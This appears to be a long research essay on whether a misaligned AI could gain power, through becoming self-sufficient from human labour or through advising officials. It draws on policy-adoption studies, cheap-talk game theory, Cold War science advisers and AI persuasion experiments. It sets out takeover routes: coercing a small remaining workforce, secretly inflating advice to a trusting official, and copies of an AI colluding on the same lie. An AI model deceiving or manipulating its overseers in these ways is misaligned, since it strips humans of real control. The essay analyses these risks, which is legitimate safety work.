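The last item on RAND's list is close to Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed this as a milestone because Cotra thought arguments about whether AGI already existed were unproductive. She was responding in part to a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". People can argue for years about what counts as most work, but it is clearer what it would mean for AIs to keep their own power stations and chip factories running.

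Researchers could estimate how many people AI still needs, though nobody can test its self-sufficiency by removing them all. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants somebody to map the process, from mines and power stations to chip factories, and record which jobs people do and which machines do. She says in Cotra and Lee that the threat changes a great deal as the number falls from a million to a thousand. Once it is in the thousands or hundreds, an AI might get by with people it had coerced, or with a few willing to betray everyone else.

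Suppose AI now needs the work of 30 million people. If machines took over 99% of that work, AI would still need about 300,000 people, probably spread over many countries. If they took over 99.99%, it would need about 3,000, who could all live in one small town. This seemingly minor technical improvement could decide whether a mass refusal was possible, but it might take a long time. Lee recalls that ten years ago the software in Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of cases correctly, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

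Lee also expects companies to use automation to produce more. They might automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest, and then expand. If machines did 99% of the work and output grew a hundredfold, the industry would still employ all 30 million people. This is a good reason to expect plenty of jobs in chip factories, but it is weaker reassurance about safety, because an AI that wanted to manage without people could accept a much smaller economy. Safety therefore depends on the minimum number of people the AI would need to survive, not on how many are employed.

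AIs that could barely keep themselves going by repairing their own machines might still lose a war against humans. In a separate post about later milestones, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage well beyond that, at which people would be worse than useless in any physical contest. Every country would rely entirely on an automated military, leaving people no force of their own to resist with, and she thinks it would then be trivial for AI to take over.

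Lee thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives. He compares the problem to flight, where aeroplanes surpass birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Human hands might likewise remain better than machines at certain jobs, although he thinks sufficiently intelligent AI would probably solve this eventually.

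If general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next two or three years, Cotra would expect the route through robots to take longer. If the number of humanoid robots grew rapidly in that time, Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner, even if the robots' hands were still poor, because factories could fit their machines with bigger knobs.

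## How far expert advice moves policy

An AI that still needs people has to get them to make the decisions it wants. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader who has learned nothing about her options approves whatever a well-informed adviser recommends. Real officials also have habits, budgets and other work. People who expect human institutions to restrain an AI think officials often ignore even good advice. Economists have tested whether they do by giving officials research results and checking what they did next.

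### Tax reminders in Brazil

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazil's mayors are directly elected and have wide control over local policy, so an adviser who convinces the mayor may change a whole town's policy.

In late 2016, researchers ran an experiment at a convention for mayors about to start a term. They randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample to invite to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. An instructor explained that, according to several trials, reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. She showed the mayors a sample letter, and they took home a short summary of the research. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns to ask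 whether they sent reminders.

In the comparison group, about 32% of towns sent reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. If the mayors who attended were otherwise typical, about 32 in every hundred would have sent reminders anyway, ten sent them because of the session, and 58 still didn't. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. But the session had no effect on whether towns used online purchasing, which it hadn't covered, so officials probably weren't just giving answers they thought would please the surveyors.

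Reminder letters are among the easiest policies to recommend because they cost little, bring in money and meet hardly any opposition. Brazilian towns were short of money, and mayors had told the researchers that they wanted more tax revenue. The advice also came through an association of municipalities that the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that officials may be slower to act on research when a policy is expensive, technically difficult or controversial. The town's new bridge would be all three, and so would most of the things a misaligned AI might want from a government, such as land for data centres or control of a power station.

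In other ways the experiment probably underestimates what an adviser could do. The mayors heard one short talk from a stranger. An adviser who saw the mayor every day could raise the subject again, answer objections and draft the letter. The advice also spread without the instructor's help. Tax officials in towns whose mayors attended held more accurate beliefs about reminders, although the researchers had invited only the mayors.

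It isn't clear how much the research itself mattered. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. If so, the mayors were responding more to the source of the advice than to its quality, and a trusted adviser could have persuaded as many of them to adopt an ineffective policy.

### Cities that ignored their own experiments

City governments can fail to act on evidence even when it comes from trials on their own residents. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that helps governments test small changes to the messages they send people. The cities went on to use a tested message in only 27% of cases. Their officials had agreed to the trials, and in an earlier draft DellaVigna and colleagues described the barriers to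 adoption as low compared with most settings.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. According to Collins's *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, cities adopted 25% of the messages that had done worse than the alternative, 25% of those that had done better by a statistically insignificant margin, and 30% of those that had done significantly better. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third to 38% in the top third. With only 73 trials, that increase could be due to chance, but the sample is also too small to show that evidence has no influence.

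A better predictor was whether the city already sent the kind of message that the trial had changed. A city that had tested a new version of an existing letter was more likely to keep it than a city that had tested an entirely new letter. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so the cost of mailing new letters is unlikely to explain it. They concluded that the main cause was probably inertia. Changes to an existing letter become part of what the city does every year, but somebody has to decide to send a new one. Experts and practitioners did not foresee this when the researchers asked them to predict the results, and both groups overestimated how closely adoption would follow the evidence.

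The low adoption rate means that even an adviser with good evidence often fails to change anything, but this inertia doesn't show that officials would refuse an AI's bad advice. A department that never gets round to adopting a good idea hasn't examined and rejected it, and it might not examine a bad one either. Some of these cities adopted messages that had done worse in their own trials. An AI that needed a city to start something new might wait a long time, but if it already drafted the city's letters, it could change the wording and rely on the city to send them as usual.

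### How officials weigh evidence

In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured how evidence changes officials' beliefs, rather than policy. They asked 764 mayors, councillors and other municipal officials to guess how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, showed most of them the result of a real study, and asked them to guess again. On average, the officials moved about a third of the way from their first guess to the study's result. About 28% didn't change their guess, though some may have changed their minds by too little for the answer scale to record.

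The researchers gave each official 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and 99% were willing to give up some of them to see a study's result. On average, they offered 45 tickets, worth about $36. But they gave their own opinions roughly twice as much weight as the study.

This might be reasonable, since one study from Jamaica or Michigan may be a poor guide to a town in Brazil. The officials also paid little attention to the size of a study, which is harder to defend. The Colombian study had 1,420 participants and the Jamaican one had 130. By the researchers' calculation, an ideal reasoner would have given the Colombian result nearly eleven times as much weight, relative to their own opinion, as the Jamaican one. The officials gave it less than twice as much.

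Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found something similar among 400 people, most of them recruited at workshops and offices of two development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. The participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw some invented results, and estimated again. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they said they knew less about such programmes.

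Participants took good news more seriously than bad. Those who saw better results than they had expected had about twice the odds of moving more than halfway to the new figure. Less consistent evidence suggested that they also gave too little attention to confidence intervals, which indicate how precise a result is. In a simulation based on these biases, a typical participant who had read six studies expected a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reasoner with the same starting beliefs expected 4.1. The participant's 95% range was also too narrow, at 2.2 points instead of 3.2.

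Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news among Brazilian officials, so it may not be universal. The errors in the simulation are also fairly small. For advisers' influence, it matters more that officials in both experiments had trouble telling strong evidence from weak. This gives an honest expert with an excellent study less influence than the study deserves and a careless or dishonest one with a poor study more. Training may not solve this, because Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between policymakers' biases and researchers'.

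How an adviser presents a result also matters. Vivalt and Coville found that participants responded better to precision when given the number of people in a study instead of the equivalent confidence interval. An adviser who knew this could help an official understand the evidence, or could leave out the figure that would have made her hesitate.

### Whose preferences US policy follows

Mayors can often act alone, but national policy involves many more people, some of whom care a great deal about the outcome. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US federal policy that pollsters asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they estimated support among middle-income and high-income people, and recorded which powerful interest groups took sides. They checked whether the government made the change within four years.

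The table gives the estimated chance that a policy is adopted when one group's support varies and the other two are neutral. For citizens, low support means about one in five are in favour, and high support means about four in five. For interest groups, low support means five are strongly opposed and none in favour, and high support means the reverse.

| Whose support varies | Low support | High support |
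|---|---|---|
| People with middle incomes | About 30% | About 30% |
| People with high incomes | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Gilens and Page conclude that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. Average citizens still often get what they want, because people with high incomes often want the same thing. Across the 1,779 issues, the preferences of people with middle and high incomes had a correlation of 0.78.

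The high correlation also makes the two groups' influence hard to separate, because the estimate depends on the issues where they disagreed. According to Overcoming Bias' *Elite Biases Make Policy Biases*, some critics think that the middle class has more influence than Gilens and Page found. A commenter on that post suggests that the causation may be reversed, with ambitious people adopting opinions that those in power already hold. The statistical model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page think this may be partly because they measured elite opinion and interest groups imperfectly, in which case both have more influence than the table shows. They accept that policy may also just be hard to predict.

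None of this measures the influence of experts. The "economic elites" in the study are people at the 90th percentile of income, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. A dentist might qualify regardless of what they know about trade policy, while many of the government's own specialists would not. An Overcoming Bias post puts the median income of a federal civil servant at $64,000. It argues that policy relies too much on consensus among elites and too little on experts, but doesn't measure this. Gilens and Page didn't record what experts recommended, so their results are consistent with experts having no influence, and also with affluent people getting their opinions from experts.

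Their results better show whom an adviser would need to convince. Winning over the general public might achieve little without the support of interest groups or affluent people. Even with that support, proposed changes often failed, and those that interest groups strongly favoured failed more than half the time. This would hinder an AI that needed a new law but help one that wanted to prevent a new law, such as a limit on the size of data centres.

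### Advice from a biased expert

The instructors and researchers in Brazil and the US apparently had no hidden aims, but a misaligned AI would, and a sensible official who knew this would be suspicious of whatever it recommended. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an expert can tell a listener when the two want somewhat different things. They modeled what economists call cheap talk, meaning claims that the speaker loses nothing by making and that, in the model's basic form, the listener can't check.

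Suppose a mayor is deciding how much to spend on a bridge, and she thinks the right amount is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100 million. Her AI adviser knows the right amount but always wants her to spend a fixed amount more. If she believed its figures, it would inflate them by that fixed amount. If she then subtracted that amount to correct for this, the AI would add twice as much, and its figures would soon be useless to her.

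Let θ be the right amount and a the amount she spends, both as fractions of $100 million. Her loss is (a − θ)², so a mistake twice as big is four times as bad. The AI's loss is (a − θ − b)², where the bias b is the extra spending it wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that in any stable arrangement, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the AI effectively reveals only which of several intervals θ lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in part of the original proof, but the theorem was right.

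The number of intervals depends on b. When the AI names an interval, the mayor's best response is to spend the amount at its midpoint. If θ lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the AI must be indifferent between naming the lower one and the higher one, because otherwise it would misreport amounts close to the boundary. The amount it wants, θ + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, shows that this condition simplifies to

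θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

where θₙ is the nth boundary. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The AI is always tempted to exaggerate, so the mayor can believe a high claim only if it is vague.

If the shortest interval has length x, then N intervals have a total length of Nx + 2N(N − 1)b. They have to cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so this total must equal 1. Since x must be more than zero, N intervals are possible only if

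2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Suppose the AI wants an extra $5 million, so b = 1/20. The left-hand side is 0.6 with three intervals, which is small enough, and 1.2 with four, which is too big. The AI can therefore convey at most three messages: that the bridge needs less than about $13 million, between $13 million and $47 million, or more than $47 million. The mayor responds by spending about $7 million, $30 million or $73 million. The AI knows the exact amount needed but cannot credibly tell her.

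If the AI wants an extra $25 million, b = 1/4. Even two intervals are now impossible, because the left-hand side is exactly 1. Suppose the AI told her only whether the bridge needed more or less than $50 million. She would spend $75 million if it said "more" and $25 million if it said "less". But for a bridge that needed $30 million, the AI would want $55 million, which is closer to 75 than to 25, so it would say "more". It would do the same whenever the bridge needed more than $25 million. Once she allowed for that, it would say "more" for anything above $12.5 million, then for anything above $6.25 million, until it said "more" every time. She would learn nothing, and would spend $50 million whatever it said.

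Making the AI more knowledgeable wouldn't raise these limits. The adviser in the model already knows the right answer, and the largest possible N depends only on the adviser's bias, b. A human engineer who knew the answer and had the same bias could convey just as much as a superintelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone would give an AI control over people who understood what it wanted.

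### Ways round the limit

The mayor could also let the AI decide. It would then overspend by b every time, which may be a smaller error than she would make by acting on its vague advice. The table compares the typical error in each case, meaning the square root of the average squared error. With no advice, she would spend $50 million and her typical error would be $29 million.

| Extra spending the AI wants | Most messages it can convey | Typical error with its advice | Error if the AI decides |
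|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7 | $6 million | $1 million |
| $5 million | 3 | $13 million | $5 million |
| $25 million | 1 | $29 million | $25 million |
| $30 million | 1 | $29 million | $30 million |

In the first three rows, the mayor does better by delegating, even though she knows that the AI is biased. When it wants an extra $25 million, its advice is useless to her, but she should still let it decide. Because her distrust limits what the AI can tell her, she has a reason to hand over the decision. This argument holds only if the AI's bias is fairly small and constant, so it doesn't apply to an AI that behaves well only until it can do great harm.

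The mayor could more safely rely on evidence she can check, such as load calculations. In cheap talk, the AI can make any claim, true or false. Wolitzky contrasts this with models of verifiable information, in which the messages an adviser can send depend on the facts. Greater knowledge could help the AI here by letting it find proofs that a human adviser would miss.

She might also try to learn more about bridges herself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader's own knowledge protects her real authority. But *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) found that an expert may reveal less to a listener who has some information of her own. She could therefore lose some of the expert's help by doing her own research.

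A biased adviser can be more informative when there is more than one thing to report. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants only to make a sale. The buyer would be wrong to trust a claim that either product is excellent, but she can believe the seller about which is better, since the seller doesn't care which one she buys. This honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer benefits too. An AI that wanted a road across the river but didn't mind where could likewise give the mayor sincere advice about the best site, which would make her more likely to build one.

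A second adviser might also help. If both know the truth, the mayor can sometimes get them to report it by choosing something both dislike whenever their reports differ. In theory, this works even if both are biased, as long as they can't agree on a lie beforehand. But two copies of the same AI might tell the same lie without having to agree on it.

All of these results assume that the mayor knows what the AI wants. If she wrongly thought that its aims matched hers, she would believe its figures, and the AI could get what it wanted by adding its bias to each one. With a bias of $25 million, a bridge that should cost $30 million would cost $55 million. The AI would have as much control as if she had delegated the decision, although she would think she had only taken advice. She might never find out, because the bridge would still work.

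## Advisers close to power

The Brazilian mayors in Hjort and colleagues' experiment heard from their adviser once, for 45 minutes. An AI that wanted to steer a government would presumably try to get closer to its leaders, like the scientists who advised presidents and prime ministers during the Second World War and the Cold War. Some of those scientists got what they wanted and others did not. Three things might explain the difference: whether the adviser could reach the leader, whether the leader already wanted what the adviser proposed, and whether rivals could check the advice.

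### Szilard and the atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. By 1939 he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so he wrote a warning to President Franklin Roosevelt and had Albert Einstein sign it. Alexander Sachs, a friend of the president, agreed to deliver it. Sachs worried that Roosevelt might overlook the letter, so he waited for a meeting on 11 October and read it to him, according to the Library of Congress (2020).

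Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) recounts that Szilard had suggested appointing a go-between for the scientists and the government, and implicitly recommended himself. Roosevelt's staff instead put a career official in charge. The committee approved $6,000 for research and took months to pay it. Szilard then tried something closer to a threat, and the money soon arrived. According to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he had drafted a letter in which Einstein warned the White House that, without funds, Szilard would publish a paper on how to make a chain reaction work in uranium.

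The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has "no doubt" that the 1939 letter was vital. The historian Alex Wellerstein is much less sure, pointing out in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that by early 1941 the committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. British scientists were more optimistic, and their findings persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, to press for a full programme. Bush had dismissed similar pleas from American physicists because they hadn't come through official channels. According to Palladium, he also disregarded an unofficial copy of the British report and went to Roosevelt only when the official one arrived months later.

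By March 1945, Szilard wanted the government to consider the long-term consequences of using the bomb, not just its value in the current war. According to CERN Courier, Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again, urging him to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died before he saw the letter. Szilard then found people in Kansas City who knew the new president, Harry Truman, and they got him an appointment at the White House. Truman wouldn't see him and sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that scientists should advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me".

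In his last attempt, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the US had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the petition went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, who held on to it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman ever saw it.

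Groves's delay may have made no difference. Four leading physicists on an official panel, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, had already rejected a proposal to demonstrate the bomb before using it. Truman may also have had no decision to reconsider. The title of Wellerstein's 2025 article, *Truman Never Ordered the Use of the Atomic Bombs*, suggests that Szilard was asking Truman to interrupt a plan that was already going ahead.

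The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had the access that Szilard lacked, but he was no more successful. In 1944, he met Roosevelt and Winston Churchill and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. Churchill dismissed the idea, but Roosevelt said he agreed with it. The next month, the two leaders secretly resolved to tell nobody and to put Bohr under surveillance.

### Lindemann, Tizard and the bombing of Germany

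Groves also looked for a way to punish Szilard. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, he wrote that day to Frederick Lindemann, who had employed Szilard at Oxford in the 1930s. Lindemann was by then Churchill's science adviser and had the sort of influence Szilard wanted.

The novelist C. P. Snow, a former scientist and civil servant, made this influence famous in *Science and Government* (1961), which describes a feud between Lindemann and another scientific adviser, Henry Tizard. In the 1930s, Tizard led the committee that backed radar. Lindemann joined it, quarrelled with the other members about priorities, and lost his place. When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann moved to the centre of government and Tizard lost most of his influence.

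In March 1942, Lindemann sent Churchill a short calculation in favour of bombing German cities. An average bomber would drop about 40 tons of bombs over its working life, and each ton that fell on a built-up area would make 100 to 200 people homeless. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs hit Germany's 58 largest towns, they would be enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless, and only about 22 million lived there.

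Other scientists could check each step of this argument, and they did. Tizard thought the estimate of destroyed houses was five times too high, and the physicist Patrick Blackett thought six, but the bombing went ahead. Snow reports that a survey after the war found the estimate had been ten times too high.

Historians now see Lindemann's victory as smaller than it once seemed. On 14 February, six weeks before he sent his calculation, the Air Ministry had ordered attacks on the morale of German civilians, so he was defending an existing policy. The official historians of the campaign, Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, still thought his paper important because it arrived when the policy had powerful critics. Tizard told Lindemann that he had no fundamental objection to bombing, but doubted that Britain would have enough aircraft to make it decisive. Snow admired Tizard, and his account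 divides the two men into hero and villain more sharply than the documents support.

Lindemann also lost some arguments. In June 1943, he told ministers that reports of a German long-range rocket were probably a hoax. His former student R. V. Jones, an intelligence officer, argued that it was real, and Churchill sided with Jones. Jones could answer Lindemann in front of Churchill, unlike Tizard, who had put his objections to the bombing figures on paper. Lindemann was sympathetic to Bohr and sat in on his meeting with Churchill, but couldn't get Churchill to take Bohr's proposal seriously.

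### Von Neumann's war and von Neumann's missiles

The mathematician John von Neumann failed with one piece of advice and succeeded with another, so his case helps separate the influence of the adviser from the appeal of the advice. He had worked on the atomic bomb, helped to found game theory, and knew many senior officers and officials. Around 1950, he favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. Some officers and officials agreed with him, but Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950, and Eisenhower's government rejected it again in a 1955 policy paper.

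It isn't clear that von Neumann ever put this proposal to a president. The best-known evidence for his view is a remark about bombing the Russians today rather than tomorrow, which *Life* magazine printed after his death. But both presidents had heard the argument from others who shared his view, and they still turned it down.

In late 1953, Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official who wanted the US to build long-range missiles, asked von Neumann to chair a committee on them. The Air Force had required missiles to land within about 1,500 feet of their targets. The committee saw that hydrogen bombs would soon be light enough for a missile to carry and powerful enough to destroy a target from two or three miles away, which made the missile far easier to build. In February 1954 it recommended an urgent programme with new management. RAND separately reached similar conclusions. The Air Force sped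 up its work that year, and in September 1955 Eisenhower gave the missile the highest national priority.

Von Neumann was equally brilliant when he argued for a missile programme and when he argued for preventive war. The missile programme gave the Air Force and the president a better way to deter the Soviet Union, which they already wanted to do. A preventive war would have required the president to adopt a different goal. It was also far more drastic, so a cautious leader might have refused it no matter who proposed it.

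### The arms controllers

Some advisers did help to change what leaders said they wanted, but it took more than a decade. From the late 1950s, a group of American researchers, including the economist Thomas Schelling, argued that defences against missiles could make nuclear war more likely. A country that could shoot down most of the missiles its rival had left after a first strike might be tempted to strike first, and the rival, fearing this, might attack early. In their view, both countries would be safer if neither could protect itself from retaliation.

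The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how these ideas spread from the researchers to US officials, and from them to the Soviet Union. In 1972, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two missile-defence sites. Adler took this as evidence that a community of experts had shaped what governments expected of each other.

*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) gives experts less of the credit. President Richard Nixon wanted missile defences, partly to trade them for limits on Soviet missiles. But the Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending, and in August 1969 the Senate funded the defences by a single vote. By late 1970, Nixon needed a diplomatic success. He privately shared many of the treaty critics' doubts but thought he couldn't get a better deal, and he used the arms controllers' language to sell the treaty to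 Congress.

Other people had their own reasons to support the treaty. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that this one appealed to people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the Soviet Union. The US kept developing new bombers and submarine missiles, and planned to have about 3,200 warheads on missiles that could each hit several targets. Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because it neglected that kind of technology.

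The arms controllers may still have made a difference by having a proposal ready when Nixon needed one. Without their work, he might have looked for his success elsewhere, or signed a treaty on something else. Szilard also deserves some of the credit. He was an early opponent of missile defences, and Adler thought very few people had been as influential in the development of arms control. He died in 1964, eight years before the treaty, so anyone who judged his influence in 1945, or even at his death, would have missed his contribution to it.

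### Did access matter, or agreement?

| Advice | Access to the leader | Did the leader already want it? | Could rivals check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1939: study the atomic bomb | Through a friend of Roosevelt | Largely, once he knew of the danger | Yes, and officials were sceptical | A small committee, then a full programme after the British report |
| Szilard, 1945: don't use the bomb yet | None | No | Yes, and leading physicists disagreed | Truman never saw the petition |
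| Lindemann, 1942: bomb German cities | Constant | Yes | Yes, and they found large errors | Britain continued the policy |
| Von Neumann, about 1950: attack the Soviet Union | Mostly through officials | No | Only by argument | Two presidents rejected the idea |
| Von Neumann's committee, 1954: build missiles | Through the Air Force | Yes | Yes, and RAND agreed | Top national priority in 1955 |
| Arms controllers, to 1972: limit missile defences | Through officials and Congress | In part, because Nixon needed a deal | Yes, in years of public debate | A treaty, but new weapons too |

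What the leader already wanted fits the results better than the adviser's access or whether anyone checked the advice. Lindemann's figures were wrong and his rivals said so, but he was recommending what Churchill's government was already doing. Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt in person and achieved nothing. But six cases can't establish a rule, and it is easier to say that a leader already wanted something after he has done it. If Roosevelt had ignored the 1939 letter, historians might now say he was too busy with Europe to take an interest in physics.

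If the pattern holds, advisers mostly influence how leaders pursue their aims, not what the aims are. Bush is another example. In 1940, he won the support of Roosevelt's closest aide and then got the president's approval for a new research agency in less than ten minutes. According to Palladium, he generally left decisions about using the weapons to generals and politicians, whereas Szilard wanted a say in those decisions as well.

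This is only partly reassuring about AI. A misaligned AI would find it very hard to persuade a president to give up power. But it might want data centres, robots and fewer delays, and a president determined to stay ahead of a rival country might want them too.

### Must an adviser be the decision-maker?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from the atomic scientists' failures that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision ..." (quoted in *Linkpost*, Langosco's 2022 review of their report). They argued that prestige, expertise, good reasoning and access to leaders were not enough, because Szilard and Bohr had much of this and leaders still ignored them. Langosco accepts a weaker version, that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved, but isn't fully convinced of the stronger claim.

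One reader of the review objected that you can't generalise from a single case, and pointed to the experts who worked on nuclear and biological arms control in the early 1970s. The atomic case also includes a counterexample, Vannevar Bush, who got much of what he wanted without being president. Another reader thought Szilard might have succeeded if Roosevelt had lived a few days longer. That seems optimistic, given how Roosevelt treated Bohr after agreeing with him.

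Even Lindemann, who had as much access as any scientist could hope for, lost the argument over the German rocket. If influencing decisions "reliably" means winning nearly every time, Burja and Lerangis are probably right that only the person in charge can do it, and even presidents lose votes in the Senate. But an adviser who won only occasionally could still do a lot of good or harm if the decisions were important.

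### The advisers nobody remembers

Famous cases are a distorted sample, even when the selection includes failures. Suppose a hundred advisers urge their leaders to take bold action, and ten succeed. If historians write about all ten successes but only a tenth of the failures, their books will contain ten advisers who succeeded and nine who failed. A reader would conclude that bold advice works about half the time, when it works only a tenth of the time.

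The failures people remember are also unusual. Szilard's petition is famous partly because he foresaw a nuclear arms race. Few people would write a book about a physicist whose bad advice a president ignored, so collections of such stories can make experts look wiser, and leaders more foolish, than they were.

Leaders also choose many of their own advisers. Suppose a president appoints people who would make the same choice as her 80% of the time. Even if she ignored them completely, her decisions would match their advice in 80% of cases, and they would seem very influential. This could partly explain Lindemann's success in 1942. Other advisers may have more influence than anybody knows, because they let the leader believe an idea was her own.

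One way to reduce these distortions is to study ordinary meetings as well as famous ones. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their foreign-policy advisers from 1947 to 1988, with 104,504 remarks by 1,134 people. It examines whether hawks, who are readier to use force, pushed presidents towards conflict.

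Most of the advisers were dead and could not be surveyed, and judging them by what they said in the meetings would have been circular. The researchers instead used Cold War surveys in which other members of the foreign-policy elite had answered questions about force and diplomacy. They modelled how the answers varied with party, education, military service and other biographical facts, then used the model to estimate how hawkish each adviser was. They gave more weight to advisers who spoke more.

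The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force. The model predicts about 0.14 conflictual decisions per meeting with the most dovish mix of advisers and about 0.42, three times as many, with the most hawkish. A president would rarely move between those extremes. Moving a quarter of the way along the range would raise the number by about a third. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference, although eight presidents are too few to be sure of that.

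The presidents did seem to want advice before making decisions. In a sample of meetings, they asked for information or opinions in about a third of their remarks, and participants openly disagreed in 64% of the meetings.

Jost and colleagues found little sign that hawkish presidents had simply appointed hawks. If they had, the advisers' apparent influence would really be the president's. Only between 4% and 18% of the variation in advisers' hawkishness was between administrations, and the rest was among people serving the same president. Leaders also have reasons besides shared views for choosing advisers. *Foreign Policy Appointments* considers appointments that strengthen a leader's position in international bargaining or improve her standing at home.

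A president who was already leaning towards force might also have invited more hawks to the meeting, or let them talk for longer. The researchers accounted for what each meeting was about, and got similar results when they counted only the officials who had a right to attend. In a separate analysis of 501 months of US history, they found that military disputes were more frequent in months when the senior advisers were more hawkish. This evidence is less convincing than an experiment, but researchers can't assign a president's advisers at random.

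Some presidents may be harder to sway than others. Elizabeth Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, compared US decisions before the Gulf War of 1991 and the Iraq War of 2003. Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and others served in both administrations, but George H. W. Bush knew far more about foreign policy than his son George W. Bush did. Saunders argued that an experienced president can supervise advisers better and leaves less room for their biases. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a leader who understands her options keeps more real authority.

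Jost and colleagues tested the idea on the meetings they studied and found that hawkish advisers had about as much effect on experienced presidents as on inexperienced ones. But with only eight presidents, they had few levels of experience to compare and could easily have missed a real difference. Saunders follows the same advisers closely, but compares only two wars, which differed in much more than the president's experience.

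The meeting records also leave out people who never got a meeting. When Szilard went to the White House in 1945, he was sent to Byrnes's house in South Carolina, so a study based on such records would not include him. The finding that conflictual decisions tripled applies to people who already had a president's attention. Lindemann got Churchill's attention through a friendship that began in 1921, nineteen years before Churchill became prime minister.

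## Whether an AI adviser would have more influence than a human one

Lindemann gave Churchill figures that were badly wrong, and British democracy survived. One reply to the story of the politician whose AI assistant turns her against an aide makes a similar argument, that an AI adviser would be one more biased expert. On this view, technical advisers are already somewhat misaligned, because they exaggerate the threats in their own field or let their politics influence what they recommend. Officials trust some of them too much and others too little, but this hasn't destroyed democracies.

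People who take this scenario seriously argue that a human adviser can influence only a few decision-makers, who still judge mostly for themselves whether he is right and what he stands to gain. An AI could advise people throughout a government at once, and it would also summarise their documents and choose which messages they saw first. These people don't have in mind a particular catastrophic decision that only an AI could talk someone into. They worry more about many decisions that are harmless individually but disastrous together.

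The two sides partly agree. The doubter makes an exception for the case where leaders can no longer follow events even with the help of rival advisers, and accepts that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI much more capable than today's. An AI might have more influence than a human because it argued better, reached more people, controlled what they read, or was right so often that they stopped checking. Of these possibilities, researchers have mostly tested how well AI argues.

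### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position out of 100 before and afterwards, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

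On average, the conversations moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move them by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 if they had disagreed at first. A month after people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the change remained.

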